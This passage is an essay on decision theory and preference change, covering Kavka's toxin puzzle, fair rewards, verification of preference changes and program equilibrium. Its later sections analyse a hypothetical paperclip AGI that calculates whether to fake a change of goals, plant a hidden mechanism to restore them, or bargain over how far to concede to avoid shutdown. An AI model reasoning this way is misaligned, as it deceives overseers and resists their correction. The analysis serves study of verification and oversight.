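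Parfit rejected Gauthier's second step in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He held that it can be rational to acquire a motive and still irrational to act on it. In an example he credits to Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him behave irrationally for a short time. The robber sees that threats no longer influence the man, so he has no reason to carry them out. Taking the drug was rational, but this doesn't make what the man does under its influence rational.

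Schwarz takes a similar view of Newcomb's problem. He thinks an agent that has bound itself to take one box carries out that plan like an automaton when the time comes, rather than making a decision based on its goals and information at the time.

This disagreement affects whether the substitution argument applies to a rational agent. If Gauthier is right, such an agent can choose to refuse the blackmailer without changing its preferences, because refusing is part of a disposition that was worth acquiring. If Parfit and Schwarz are right, an agent that is still free to decide, and decides rationally, will pay when the letter arrives, so it can't carry out a policy of refusing unless it first makes a bet, binds itself or comes to hate paying. Soares's confidence that he could follow through is evidence that some people can carry out such policies, but Parfit could accept this and still call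 their refusal irrational.

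## When the reward depends on the preference itself

A policy can replace a change of preferences only if other people respond to what the agent will do. Some rewards are preference-dependent, meaning they depend on what the agent wants and not only on what it does. The villain with the neuroscanner offers such a reward, since he spares only agents that have the utility function he demands.

Other rewards depend on an agent's acts, its policy or its decision procedure. The table's example of a decision procedure comes from Yudkowsky and Soares.

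| What earns the reward | Example |
|---|---|
| An act | A barista hands a latte to anyone who pays $3.95 |
| A policy | A blackmailer leaves alone anyone she expects to refuse |
| A decision procedure | A mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts follows EDT |
| A preference | A patron gives $1,000,000 to anyone who comes to love a certain lighthouse |

Comparing two agents that have the same policy but different preferences shows whether a reward depends on the policy or on the preference itself. A perfect blackmailer leaves alone both an FDT agent and a causal agent that hates paying, because neither would pay her, so she rewards the policy. The patron rewards the preference, and would treat two agents differently if both looked after the lighthouse but only one loved it.

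Many rewards that seem to depend on preferences really depend on policies, as Alice's cooperation with the AGI did. An employer who wants staff to love their work may be content if they do it well. But a woman who wants her husband to love her wouldn't have what she wanted even if he resolved always to act lovingly and never failed to.

### A patron with a scanner

In the invented lighthouse case, the patron has a scanner that reads utility functions accurately. She pays an agent $1,000,000 if it comes to value the lighthouse for its own sake. The agent she approaches wants only money and can rewrite its utility function. If it makes the change, it will later spend $100,000 on repairs, which is a pure loss by its original utility function. Whether it should change depends on when she decides to pay.

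Suppose she will scan the agent tomorrow and pay according to the result. Changing today then earns $1,000,000 and costs $100,000, so it is worth $900,000 by the original utility function. Causal, evidential and functional agents all make the change, because it causes the payment. An agent that spent $100,000 on the lighthouse without coming to love it would get nothing back, so the best policy that keeps the original utility function is to spend nothing, which is worth $0. The substitution argument fails because this policy is worth $900,000 less than changing.

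Now suppose that she studied the agent last week and put $1,000,000 in an account if she predicted that it would change. The agent can't see the balance until it has decided. A causal agent reasons as it does in Newcomb's problem. The money is either there or not, and changing would cost $100,000 in both cases, so it keeps its utility function. An FDT agent treats her forecast as depending on its decision. If her forecasts are right with probability r, its options are worth:

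- Change: r × $1,000,000 − $100,000
- Keep: (1 − r) × $1,000,000

Changing is better if r is above 55%. When r is 99%, changing is worth $890,000 and keeping is worth $10,000. The evidential agent gets the same figures and also changes. A causal agent that learned of the offer before she studied the agent would pay up to $880,000 to bind itself to change.

If the agent can see the balance, the evidential agent keeps its utility function too, because it already knows whether it has the million. For the FDT agent, the case becomes like the transparent boxes. If the patron forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full account, a policy of changing only if the money is there is worth r × $900,000, and a policy of never changing is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000. Changing is better if r is above about 52.6%. In that case, an FDT agent that sees the million gives itself a love of lighthouses that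 will cost it $100,000, even though nobody can take the million back.

In the last version, she pays according to the agent's starting utility function. She inspected it before the agent made any choices, found that it valued only money, and paid nothing. Changing it now would cost the agent $100,000 and earn nothing, so every agent that knows its starting utility function keeps it. FDT doesn't help because the starting utility function is an input to the agent's decision calculation, whereas a forecast depends on the decision because both come from the same calculation. The FDT agent therefore holds its starting utility function fixed, as it holds the lesion fixed in the smoking case. UDT doesn't help either, since a policy assigns actions to observations and no action can alter what the agent wanted at the start. Only the agent's designer could have secured the reward, by giving the agent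 a different utility function at the start.

| When the patron decides | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Functional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent has had its chance to change | Changes, gains $900,000 | Changes, gains $900,000 | Changes, gains $900,000 |
| Earlier, by a hidden forecast that is right 99% of the time | Keeps, gains $10,000 | Changes, gains $890,000 | Changes, gains $890,000 |
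| Earlier, by the starting utility function | Keeps, gains $0 | Keeps, gains $0 | Keeps, gains $0 |

When the patron pays based on a forecast, FDT gives the agent a reason to change its preferences even though the change can no longer cause the payment. The agent still has to change them, because that is what she forecasts. If she had forecast only whether the agent would spend $100,000 on repairs, an FDT agent could have spent it and still cared only about money.

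### Are such rewards fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims for FDT to fair problems, in which the agent's payoff depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They accept that any decision theory can do badly in unfair problems. For example, a mind reader who pays only followers of EDT would give an FDT agent nothing, but they think this is little evidence about which theory is better for making decisions.

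As an example of unfair treatment, they imagine a predictor who scans an agent's brain, works out that it follows CDT and punishes it for that. Newcomb's predictor is different because she doesn't care why an agent takes one box. The distinction rests on what an agent can control. One might argue that agents have no say in which decision procedure they run, but it is much harder to argue that they have no say in what they do.

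Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss rewards for preferences. By their test, the patron who pays based on a forecast seems fair, because rewriting its utility function is an action available to the agent, like taking one box, and she pays any agent she expects to do it, whatever decision theory it follows. The reasoning behind the test supports the same conclusion, since this agent has some control over what it wants. For an agent that can't rewrite itself, the offer is no fairer than a prize for having blue eyes. Paying agents for the utility function they started with is unfair to all of them, because none of them chose it.

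However, the offer passes the test only if the patron pays for the act of changing, or if all the agents start with the same preferences. If she paid anyone she expected to love the lighthouse next week, an agent that had always loved it and an agent that wanted only money could both do nothing, and only the first would be paid. The offer would then fail the test because the two agents would receive different payoffs for the same behaviour.

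The same reasoning applies to decision procedures. If a mind reader pays agents that she expects to adopt EDT tomorrow, and adopting it is one of their options, she is rewarding an act. On this reading, a reward is fair if the agent can choose the rewarded feature within the problem, even if that feature is a state of its own mind. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a case with no such choice, in which a powerful being destroys any agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory. No reasoning can save an agent that is using that theory when the being judges it, and Casper gives this as a reason FDT is hard to formalise for every situation.

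Read literally, Yudkowsky and Soares's informal test also counts as fair a game of theirs that they consider unfair. The game punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent. If the copy presses the left of two buttons, anyone who presses the right one avoids the punishment. The FDT agent can't avoid it, because the copy always presses the same button as the agent.

They know of no general way to construct a matching game for another decision theory, but one is easier to construct for preferences. The patron could offer every agent $1,000,000 to love something it doesn't yet care about, with the change costing the agent $100,000 by its original utility function. No agent would then have an advantage because of its initial preferences.

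A causal decision theorist who considers Newcomb's problem itself unfair will object in the same way to the patron's account once she has made her forecast, because the agent can no longer control the balance. Schwarz also asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour, and each theory's followers can answer in a way that suits them:

- If an outcome depends on every act that is evidence for it, the smoking lesion is a fair problem, and the evidential agents that refrain come out ahead.
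- If dependence means causal influence, the patron is fair when she pays after a scan and unfair when she pays on a forecast, and causal agents do as well as anyone in fair problems.
- If dependence includes accurate forecasts but leaves out lesions, FDT agents do best.

Schwarz concludes that the reading on which FDT wins is tailored to FDT, and that nobody has an independent standard by which FDT always outperforms the other decision theories.

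Yudkowsky and Soares answer the related charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They think the charge can explain away the success of a theory that is known to fail elsewhere, such as the rule of choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet. But critics who use it alone against a new theory assume that taking one box is irrational, which is the question in dispute. This is a good answer, but Yudkowsky and Soares also assume something in dispute. If they call a problem fair because the payoff depends on a forecast of the agent's act, they assume that the agent should take such forecasts into account, which a causal decision theorist denies. Fairness therefore can't settle which theory is right, but it can still separate the rewards an agent might get by choosing differently from those it could get only by having been a different agent.

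### Kavka's toxin puzzle

An intention is harder to classify than a preference or a policy. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers a man $1,000,000 to intend, at midnight, to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention at midnight. If he does, he will be paid by ten in the morning, hours before he is due to drink the toxin, and he will be free to change his mind.

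He cannot intend to drink the toxin while planning to pour it away once he has the million, because a man who plans at midnight to pour it away does not intend to drink it. He would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, but by the afternoon drinking will bring him only the illness, and he knows this at midnight.

His son suggests that he give himself a separate incentive to drink. He could sign a contract to donate everything he owns to his least favourite political party if he doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill him if he doesn't. These would work like Schelling's bet, but the billionaire's terms forbid them, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. The man then hopes to find that earlier winners were the people who drank. His nephew, a private investigator, discovers that nobody has had the offer before. In an alternative Kavka mentions, the nephew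 finds that past winners drank less often than past losers.

Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions simply by willing them. He regards an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, which are features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. Reasons therefore limit what a person can intend, much as evidence limits what he can believe. Kavka also concludes that a person can have reason to intend an act but no reason to do it, like the man who is offered a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin.

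*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* considers a strict version of the first lesson, on which someone deliberating about whether to intend an act can respond only to reasons for the act itself. Several philosophers object that people sometimes form an intention for the benefits of having it rather than of carrying it out, which Michael Bratman calls autonomous benefits. For example, a traveller might settle tonight on one of two equally good routes so that she can stop worrying and sleep. The objection makes the strict version doubtful, but it doesn't show that the man can get his million, because he would lose a day to illness by drinking the toxin, while the traveller loses nothing by following the route she chose.

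### Is it rational to drink?

If drinking were rational, the man could foresee that he would drink, and so could intend to. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy 2009) describes this as probably the most popular reply among philosophers. Its best-known defender is Gauthier, whose constrained maximisers keep agreements they could profitably break.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the effects of both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. Someone who always asks what would be best from then on can't sincerely intend to drink the toxin, so he doesn't get the $1 million. Someone who considers only acts compatible with his earlier commitments can intend to drink it, and later drinks it. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000,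 he ends up $990,000 better off. Gauthier concludes that drinking the toxin is rational when the time comes.

Gauthier limits such commitments, whereas UDT does not. He thinks a rational agent can't commit itself to an act if it expects the act to leave it worse off than if it had made no commitment. Drinking the toxin passes this test. Refusing a blackmailer whose letter has already arrived would fail it if one applied the test to that act alone, because the refusal costs $1,000,000 and an uncommitted agent would have lost $1,000.

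Levy considers two objections to Gauthier. The first is that the man has a better plan, which is to intend to drink and then change his mind. Gauthier can answer that nobody can carry out this plan, because a man who expects to change his mind doesn't have the intention. The second objection, which Levy considers decisive, is that although intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither, it doesn't follow that drinking is better than not drinking. Gauthier calls the whole course of action rational because its outcome is better than that of the alternative course. Levy argues that by the same standard, one should compare the outcomes of drinking and not drinking, and not drinking is better because it avoids a day of pain. A rational course of action can thus contain an irrational act. Levy adds that believing that drinking is rational might be useful, but this wouldn't make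 the belief true.

A follower of UDT would refuse to apply the standard twice. They would judge policies by their outcomes, and acts by whether they belong to the best policy. Levy can fairly ask why they stop there. Gauthier's reason is that rational deliberation would otherwise defeat its own purpose, and that it would be a mistake to accept such an account of rationality when another is available. This is a reason to prefer his account for anyone who thinks the point of deliberating well is to end up better off. Levy doesn't think rationality has to guarantee that they will.

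Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin puzzle. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, endorses Bratman's suggestion that one should ask whether the agent would later regret the choice. This test distinguishes the toxin case from ordinary temptation. A woman who skips the gym may later wish she had gone, so she has a reason to keep to her plan, whereas a man who has his million and has poured the toxin away has nothing to regret.

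### A policy of drinking or a desire to drink

For an FDT agent, a policy of drinking seems to be enough. If it knows itself well, it can't expect at midnight to drink unless it will. Its intention at midnight and its act the next afternoon therefore depend on the same calculation. The agent gains $990,000 if that calculation leads to drinking, and nothing if it leads to pouring the toxin away, because the agent would foresee this at midnight. So the agent will drink and can intend to. The nephew's finding that winners drank less often than losers needn't matter, because it may only show that the earlier winners were bad at predicting themselves.

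Kavka could reply that this agent still has no reason to drink, since drinking doesn't bring about the payment. FDT and CDT differ on whether it has a reason, but the scanner only has to detect an intention. It would be strange to deny that an agent intends to drink if it has decided to, knows that it will and then does.

A causal agent can't use this solution because, with its original preferences, it would pour the toxin away. It could get the million if it came to want to drink. Kavka comes close to this when he says that a promise to oneself might help someone who takes pride in never releasing himself from such promises. A man with enough of this pride would rather be ill than break his word, so he would drink and could intend to. Kavka stipulates that the man in the puzzle isn't like that, and the ban on hypnosis and similar tricks presumably stops him from becoming so before midnight.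 Without the ban, acquiring the pride would be worth $990,000 by his original utility function, as much as the FDT agent gains by its policy. The substitution argument therefore holds for the toxin, provided that the agent can carry out the policy.

Intending to drink the toxin would not be enough if the billionaire paid for a desire to drink it. People often intend to do things that they don't want to do for their own sake, such as going to the dentist. An FDT agent that intended to drink but was disgusted by the toxin would get the million if the billionaire paid for the intention, but nothing if the billionaire paid for the desire.

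A reward for a desire could also be easier to exploit, because the man can want the toxin without expecting to drink it. He might truly want it when the scanner checks at midnight, even though he knows the desire will pass by morning. He would then keep the whole $1,000,000 and avoid the illness. This wouldn't earn him a reward for an intention, because he can't intend to drink unless he expects to, and a man who expects his desire to pass also expects not to drink.

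Mistakes by the scanner change the expected payoffs but not the structure of the problem. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) models the offer mathematically and derives a course of action that he considers irrational. In his version, the man states his intention and a lie detector tests the statement. Wapner cites estimates that current lie detectors are right about 70% to 80% of the time. If the detector is right 75% of the time and the illness counts as a $10,000 loss, an agent that claims to intend to drink expects $740,000 if its policy is to drink and $250,000 if its policy is to pour the toxin away. With the same loss, an FDT agent should drink as long as the detector is right more than 50.5% of the time. A causal agent claims the intention, pours the toxin away and hopes the detector has made a mistake.

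### The smallest change that earns the reward

An agent should find out exactly what a reward depends on before it changes its utility function. It needs to change its preferences only if no act, policy or commitment open to it would earn the reward, or if all the options that would earn it have greater downsides than changing its preferences.

Several new utility functions may then qualify. For each of them, U′, the agent can calculate

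Net gain from U′ = reward for U′ − loss caused by acting on U′

and measure both terms by its original utility function. It should adopt the function with the highest net gain, provided that this is above zero. When all the qualifying functions earn the same reward, the best one is the one that causes the smallest loss. This may not be the smallest alteration to the agent's code. A love of all old buildings might be simpler to write down than a love of one lighthouse, but it could lead the agent to spend its money on every ruin it came across.

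The strength of the new desire matters as well as its object. Suppose a causal agent can make itself want to drink the toxin. The desire has to be worth more than $10,000 to outweigh the illness. If it is worth k dollars and somebody steals the vial, the agent will pay up to k − $10,000 to get it back. With a desire worth $11,000, it would waste at most $1,000. With one worth $1,000,000, it might waste $990,000, nearly everything it had gained. Patrick could make his penalty for giving in to blackmail very large without losing anything, as long as it kept threats away, because a penalty gives an agent something to avoid rather than something to pursue.

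The agent shouldn't make the desire too weak either. If it thinks at midnight that the illness might be as bad as losing $12,000, a desire worth $11,000 will leave it unsure whether it will drink, and the scanner may not find a definite intention. The desire must be strong enough for the agent to be confident at midnight that it will drink. If it then learns in the morning that the illness will be worse than it thought and decides not to drink, this is a gain by its original utility function.

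The agent could also limit the loss by making the desire temporary. If the patron scans the agent only once, the agent would do best to adopt a love of the lighthouse that ends before the repairs are due. This would raise its gain from $900,000 to $1,000,000. A patron who thought of this would pay only for a lasting love, and would need some way to check that it would last.

Sometimes a larger change earns a larger reward. The paperclip AGI gave its programmers' desires as much weight as paperclips. Suppose that a smaller concession would have partly reassured them, with these invented figures:

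| Weight on programmers' desires | Chance that they leave it running | Output if they do | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1,000 tons | 100 tons |
| 20% | 80% | 800 tons | 640 tons |
| 35% | 95% | 650 tons | 617.5 tons |
| 50% | 100% | 500 tons | 500 tons |

Of these four options, a weight of 20% is best by the AGI's original utility function, though it leaves a one-in-five chance that the programmers will switch the AGI off. Raising the weight to 35% would lower that chance, but not by enough to make up for the lost paperclips. The programmers would prefer a larger weight, and they can get it by refusing to leave the AGI running for anything less than 50%. The AGI would then do best to adopt a weight of 50%, since 500 tons is still five times what it could expect if it didn't change.

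## How others can verify that preferences have changed

The paperclip AGI would do even better if the programmers wrongly believed that it had changed its preferences. It could then stay running and make 1,000 tons of paperclips instead of 500, so, as Miller and colleagues point out, it would gain more from a successful pretence than from a real change. Other agents can work this out too, and will want evidence that is hard to fake.

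### Four things to verify

Suppose an agent that wanted only money tells the patron that it now loves her lighthouse. She first needs to know that its utility function has changed, so that it values the lighthouse for its own sake and not just as a way to get her million.

She also needs to know that this function governs what the agent does. A program could contain a file, labelled as its utility function, that gives the lighthouse great weight, but choose its actions using a different file. An inspector who read only the labelled file would notice nothing wrong. A better check would be to change that file in a test copy of the program and see whether the copy's choices change.

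The new function also has to last for as long as she cares about it, but an agent that loves the lighthouse only temporarily will pass any test she gives it this week.

Finally, no copy or delegate should still be pursuing the original utility function. Before changing, the agent might have signed over its future income to a hidden copy of itself that still wants only money. The changed agent would then truthfully say that it loves the lighthouse, but it would have no money to spend on it.

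Miller and colleagues suggest several ways an agent could provide evidence that its preferences have changed. It could show others its code, perhaps after rewriting it to make its utility function easier to read. A group of agents that want to keep the rest of their code private could let a shared program read each agent's code and report only its utility function. These methods mostly help show whether the new function is in place. Even an agent that shares all its code has not shown that no other copy exists.

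An agent's actions also reveal its preferences, unless it is willing to act against its own interests to mislead people. How much an action reveals depends on how much more likely a sincere agent is to take it than a pretender is. Suppose the patron thinks the agent is equally likely to be sincere or pretending, then learns that it spent $100,000 on repairs when it thought nobody would find out. If a sincere agent would do this 90% of the time and a pretender 10% of the time, she should be 90% confident that it is sincere. If the agent had instead known that she was watching and that her million depended on the repairs, a pretender would have paid for them too, so she would have learned nothing about its preferences.

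### Hidden reversal

Miller and colleagues then imagine that the paperclip AGI has become powerful enough to do as it likes with humanity. With its original utility function, it would turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to because its preferences really did change. However, it realises that its past self had a reason to prepare for this moment. By the original function, the best plan was to fake the change, and a plan almost as good was to change its preferences but leave behind a mechanism that would later change them back.

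The AGI doesn't remember doing this, and it remembers its past self as not clever enough to have managed it. However, that self might have given it false memories, so it spends considerable computing power searching itself for a hidden mechanism. It also considers destroying itself, since becoming a paperclip maximiser again would be a terrible outcome by its new utility function, but decides the risk is too small to justify this.

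An agent in this position sincerely intends to keep its new preferences, even if a mechanism will later restore the old ones against its will. Its new utility function governs its actions, and it would pass a perfect lie detector test if asked about that intention. A verifier therefore can't treat sincerity as proof that the change will last.

The changed agent can help the verifier search, since it also wants to find any mechanism that would restore its old code. But the past self could have foreseen the search and put the mechanism somewhere else, for example by paying a delegate to break in and restore the code. Miller and colleagues expect many kinds of AGI to take precautions against being changed back. They add that changing is less valuable because these precautions use resources and because other agents fear the change won't last.

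### How often pretence must fail

A simple prisoner's dilemma shows how good the verification has to be. Both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The other player moves first, and the agent sees her move before making its own. The agent says that it has acquired a strong preference for returning cooperation. The other player inspects the agent and cooperates unless she finds that the claim is false.

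If the change is real, both cooperate and the agent gets 3. If the agent is pretending and she doesn't notice, it defects against her and gets 5. If she does notice, both defect and it gets 1. Let d be the probability that she detects a pretence. By the agent's original utility function, pretending is worth

5(1 − d) + 1 × d = 5 − 4d

which is less than 3 only if d is above 50%.

The paperclip AGI happens to face the same threshold. If the programmers would switch it off if they caught it pretending, then pretending is worth 1,000(1 − d) tons and changing is worth 500. In the story, the AGI decides against pretending because the programmers would be too likely to catch it at its current level of intelligence. A more intelligent AGI might decide to pretend.

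If d is below 50% in the prisoner's dilemma, every agent that can choose will pretend to have changed its preferences. The other player knows this, so she defects even when her inspection finds nothing, and everybody gets 1. An agent that would gladly have changed loses 2 because it couldn't prove the change. The agent therefore has its own reason to want a better inspection, which explains why Miller and colleagues' AGI rewrites its code to make its goals more transparent.

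Inspections can also reject agents that have really changed. If this happens with probability f, a real change is worth 3 − 2f, and d has to be above 50% + f/2. An inspector who wrongly rejects 20% of changed agents must therefore detect more than 60% of pretenders. Stricter inspection can even make pretending more attractive than really changing. Suppose an inspector who detected 55% of pretenders and rejected no changed agents becomes stricter, and now detects 60% of pretenders but also rejects 30% of changed agents. A real change is now worth 2.4 and pretending is worth 2.6.

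An agent faking a preference change will choose whichever method is hardest to detect, so the average quality of the inspector's checks doesn't matter. If she would find a decoy file, a missing preference or a reversal mechanism 90% of the time, but a hidden delegate only 30% of the time, the agent will use a delegate and expect a payoff of 3.8.

An agent is less likely to profit from a hidden reversal if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose they play ten times and she inspects the agent only at the start. An agent that really changes gets 30. One that plants a mechanism to change it back just before the last round gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 if she misses the mechanism, and 10 if she finds it and defects in every round. The mechanism is therefore worth planting only if she would find it less than about 9% of the time. Deterrence is much harder if the last round matters much more than the others,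 as it would for an AGI that had become powerful enough not to need anyone's help. If defecting in that round were worth 500, she would have to find the mechanism more than 96% of the time to deter the agent from planting it.

### A verifier who also predicts

The verifier may be able to predict the agent as well as inspect it. Suppose she forecasts in advance whether the agent will really change its preferences or only pretend to, and is right with probability r. She cooperates only if she forecast a real change and her inspection finds nothing wrong. The agent chooses without knowing the forecast.

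A causal agent treats the forecast as fixed. If p is the agent's probability that she forecast a real change, changing is worth 1 + 2p and pretending is worth 1 + 4p(1 − d). Changing is better only if d is above 50%, whatever p is, so her skill at prediction doesn't affect what the agent does.

For an FDT agent, the forecast depends on the decision:

- Change: 1 + 2r
- Pretend: 1 + 4(1 − r)(1 − d)

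Without inspection, changing is better if r is above two thirds. If her forecasts are right 90% of the time and her inspection detects 25% of pretenders, changing is worth 2.8 on average and pretending 1.3. The FDT agent therefore changes. The causal agent pretends and does worse, because she usually foresees it.

The FDT agent may not need to change its preferences. If she cares only about whether it will return her cooperation, and both her forecast and her inspection are about that, a policy of returning it also earns 2.8. But if she forecasts its move and inspects its utility function, she will reject an unchanged agent 25% of the time, even though it would have cooperated. The policy then earns 1 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 2.35, so the agent does better to change its preferences as long as this reduces its payoff by less than 0.45 in other ways.

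### Visible preferences under selection

Economists have used models of evolution to study whether people who want something other than their own payoffs can get higher payoffs than people who want only those payoffs. In these models, types of people with higher payoffs become more common through inheritance or imitation, and nobody chooses a utility function. Payoffs therefore play the role that the original utility function plays for an agent considering a change to its preferences.

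Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, proved a very general result of this kind. Each player in their model acts to maximise

perceived payoff = true payoff + distortion

and the size of the distortion depends on the player's type. A player of type zero has no distortion. Other types might be altruistic, spiteful or overconfident. The players see each other's types and reach an equilibrium in which each does the best she can by her perceived payoff. For almost every game in which strategies vary continuously, and almost every kind of distortion, some amount of it gives a player a higher true payoff than having none, if the opponent has none. Selection therefore never leaves a population made up only of type zero. The journal version, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), reaches the same conclusion.

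The proof compares two effects of a very small distortion. First, the distortion moves the player's action slightly away from the best one, but she loses almost nothing because her payoff barely changes near the best action. Second, it changes her opponent's action, which usually has a non-negligible effect on her payoff. If that effect is harmful, a small distortion in the opposite direction will help.

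One of their examples could describe two firms, each with a profit per unit of 100 minus its own output minus half its rival's output. If both firms estimate their profit correctly, each produces 40 units and earns 1,600. If one firm visibly overestimates its profit per unit by 5, it produces about 42.7 units, its rival cuts back to about 39.3, and the overconfident firm earns about 1,607. In the long run, selection makes every firm overconfident by about 5.3, and each earns about 1,551.

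Heifetz and colleagues then let the firms see each other's types in only some of their meetings. With the same figures, their formula gives these results:

| Share of meetings in which types are visible | Overconfidence in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.26 |
| 50% | 2.65 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 0 |

In this example, a partly visible preference is still worth having, but only in a weaker form. When nobody can see its overconfidence, a firm produces too much and its rival doesn't respond.

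They also allow players to fake their type, which reduces their payoff by c times the square of the difference between the real distortion and the displayed one. This is meant to cover signs such as blushing, which someone could suppress only by having slower automatic reactions to danger. In the long run, the displayed distortion is larger than the real one by a factor of 1 + 1/(4c). If c is 1, firms are overconfident by 4.2 and appear overconfident by 5.3. If c is 0.01, they still appear overconfident by 5.3 but are really overconfident by only 0.2, so when faking is easy, most of the displayed change is fake.

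Their theorem does not cover equilibria like mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where players have only a few actions and a slight distortion doesn't change behaviour. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) covers such games. Pairs from a large population meet at random and play a symmetric game, each player guided by her own preferences, and selection again follows the true payoffs. According to Heifetz and colleagues, an early version of the paper showed that when preferences are visible, wanting only one's own payoff can't survive at a symmetric equilibrium that is worse than the best symmetric outcome.

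The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why it matters whether others can see an agent's preferences. Suppose everybody defects, and then a few newcomers arrive who would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Newcomers who recognise each other can cooperate and get 3 each. They defect against everyone else and get 1, the same as the original population always gets, so the newcomers spread. If preferences are invisible, newcomers can't recognise each other, and the outcome must be an equilibrium of the true payoffs, which here means that everybody defects.

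Preferences can be only partly visible because the signal of them rarely appears or because it reveals little. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal which fully reveals the opponent's preferences can upset an equilibrium even if it very rarely appears, a result that Pardo (2017) describes as surprising in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*. In the example, newcomers who recognise each other in only 1% of their meetings still get 1.02 from each other on average, and lose nothing in the other 99%. Pardo proves that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who deviates does worse) is instead stable, however often the signal appears.

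Suppose a tenth of the population are newcomers who cooperate whenever a signal indicates that the other agent is also a newcomer. If the signal is right 51% of the time, newcomers cooperate in nearly half their meetings with defectors. Their average payoff is about 0.7, while the defectors' is about 1.2. An agent that wants others to respond to its new preferences may therefore gain more from an occasional conclusive inspection than from constant weak signals.

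### Secret contracts

People can also get the benefit of different preferences by hiring somebody who has them. A company owner might pay her manager according to sales instead of profit, so that he competes more aggressively and rivals back off. If the rivals can read his contract, this works like a visible change of utility function.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concludes that hiring a manager under a secret contract does not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if two conditions hold. The owner and manager must have the same preferences over income and effort, and everybody must know that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting a manager to do his job. Rivals can't respond to terms they don't see, so the owner will write whatever contract is best given what she expects them to do. The rivals expect this, so the game goes as it would have without the manager.

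Katz adds that these conditions typically don't hold. Owners often write contracts to motivate managers or share risks with them, and these contracts can commit the manager as a side effect. Rivals may then have good reason to expect the manager to act differently from the owner, even if they never see the contract.

In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) found another exception, in games where players take turns and can see whether the other side has hired a delegate. In their example, one player makes an offer that another accepts or rejects. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, a high offer gives the proposer $1 and the responder $5, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If the responder plays for herself, she would accept the low offer, so the proposer makes it.

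Now suppose she can hire a delegate for a total cost of less than $4. A tough contract pays him for rejecting low offers and accepting high ones, while a weak contract pays him for accepting either. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. He may reason that she would not have spent money on a delegate only to accept the low offer, so the contract must be tough. If so, he makes the high offer, and she gains more than she spent. In other equilibria she hires nobody, because the proposer would think a weak contract likely enough to risk a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok argue that such beliefs are unreasonable. They also assume that she can't renegotiate the contract after the game begins.

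This argument relies on the responder having no reason to cheat. Once the high offer has arrived, a weak contract earns her no more than a tough one. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma does have a reason to cheat, since a successful pretence earns 5 and a real change earns 3. If it visibly pays for an expensive modification to its own code that nobody can inspect, the payment is therefore weak evidence that the modification is real.

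Secret delegates are also a danger to the verifier. If she can't see whom an agent hired before it changed its preferences, she should expect that it gave them whatever instructions best served its original utility function.

### Programs that read each other

Players who can read each other's code may not need to know anything about each other's preferences. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in games where each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code as input and returns an action. The programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

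Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates it with a program called IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit IsMeBot get 3 each in the prisoner's dilemma above. If only one submits IsMeBot, it defects against the other player, who gets at most 1. Both players still care only about their own payoffs, yet they cooperate in a one-shot game.

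IsMeBot is fragile, however. If one player adds a comment to her copy, the two programs no longer match and both defect, even though comments don't affect how a program runs.

Readable code also doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium can be reproduced as a program equilibrium if each player submits a program that ignores its input and always takes the equilibrium action. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, because neither player can gain by replacing her program when the other will defect whatever it reads.

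### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz and colleagues developed sturdier programs that can cooperate without having identical code. One of them, FairBot, reads the other program and looks for a proof, within some formal system of logic, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it isn't obvious what they will do. If they ran each other's code to find out, they would never finish. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains how proof avoids this problem. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and write □P for "the formal system contains a proof of P".

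1. FairBot cooperates with its copy if it finds a proof that the copy will cooperate. So if □P is true, P is true.
2. This follows directly from FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove it. It contains a proof of □P → P.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove □A → A for some statement A, it can also prove A.
4. The system can therefore prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds this proof, and both cooperate.

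The surprising part is that the system never has to prove □P first. Proving the conditional in step 2 is enough.

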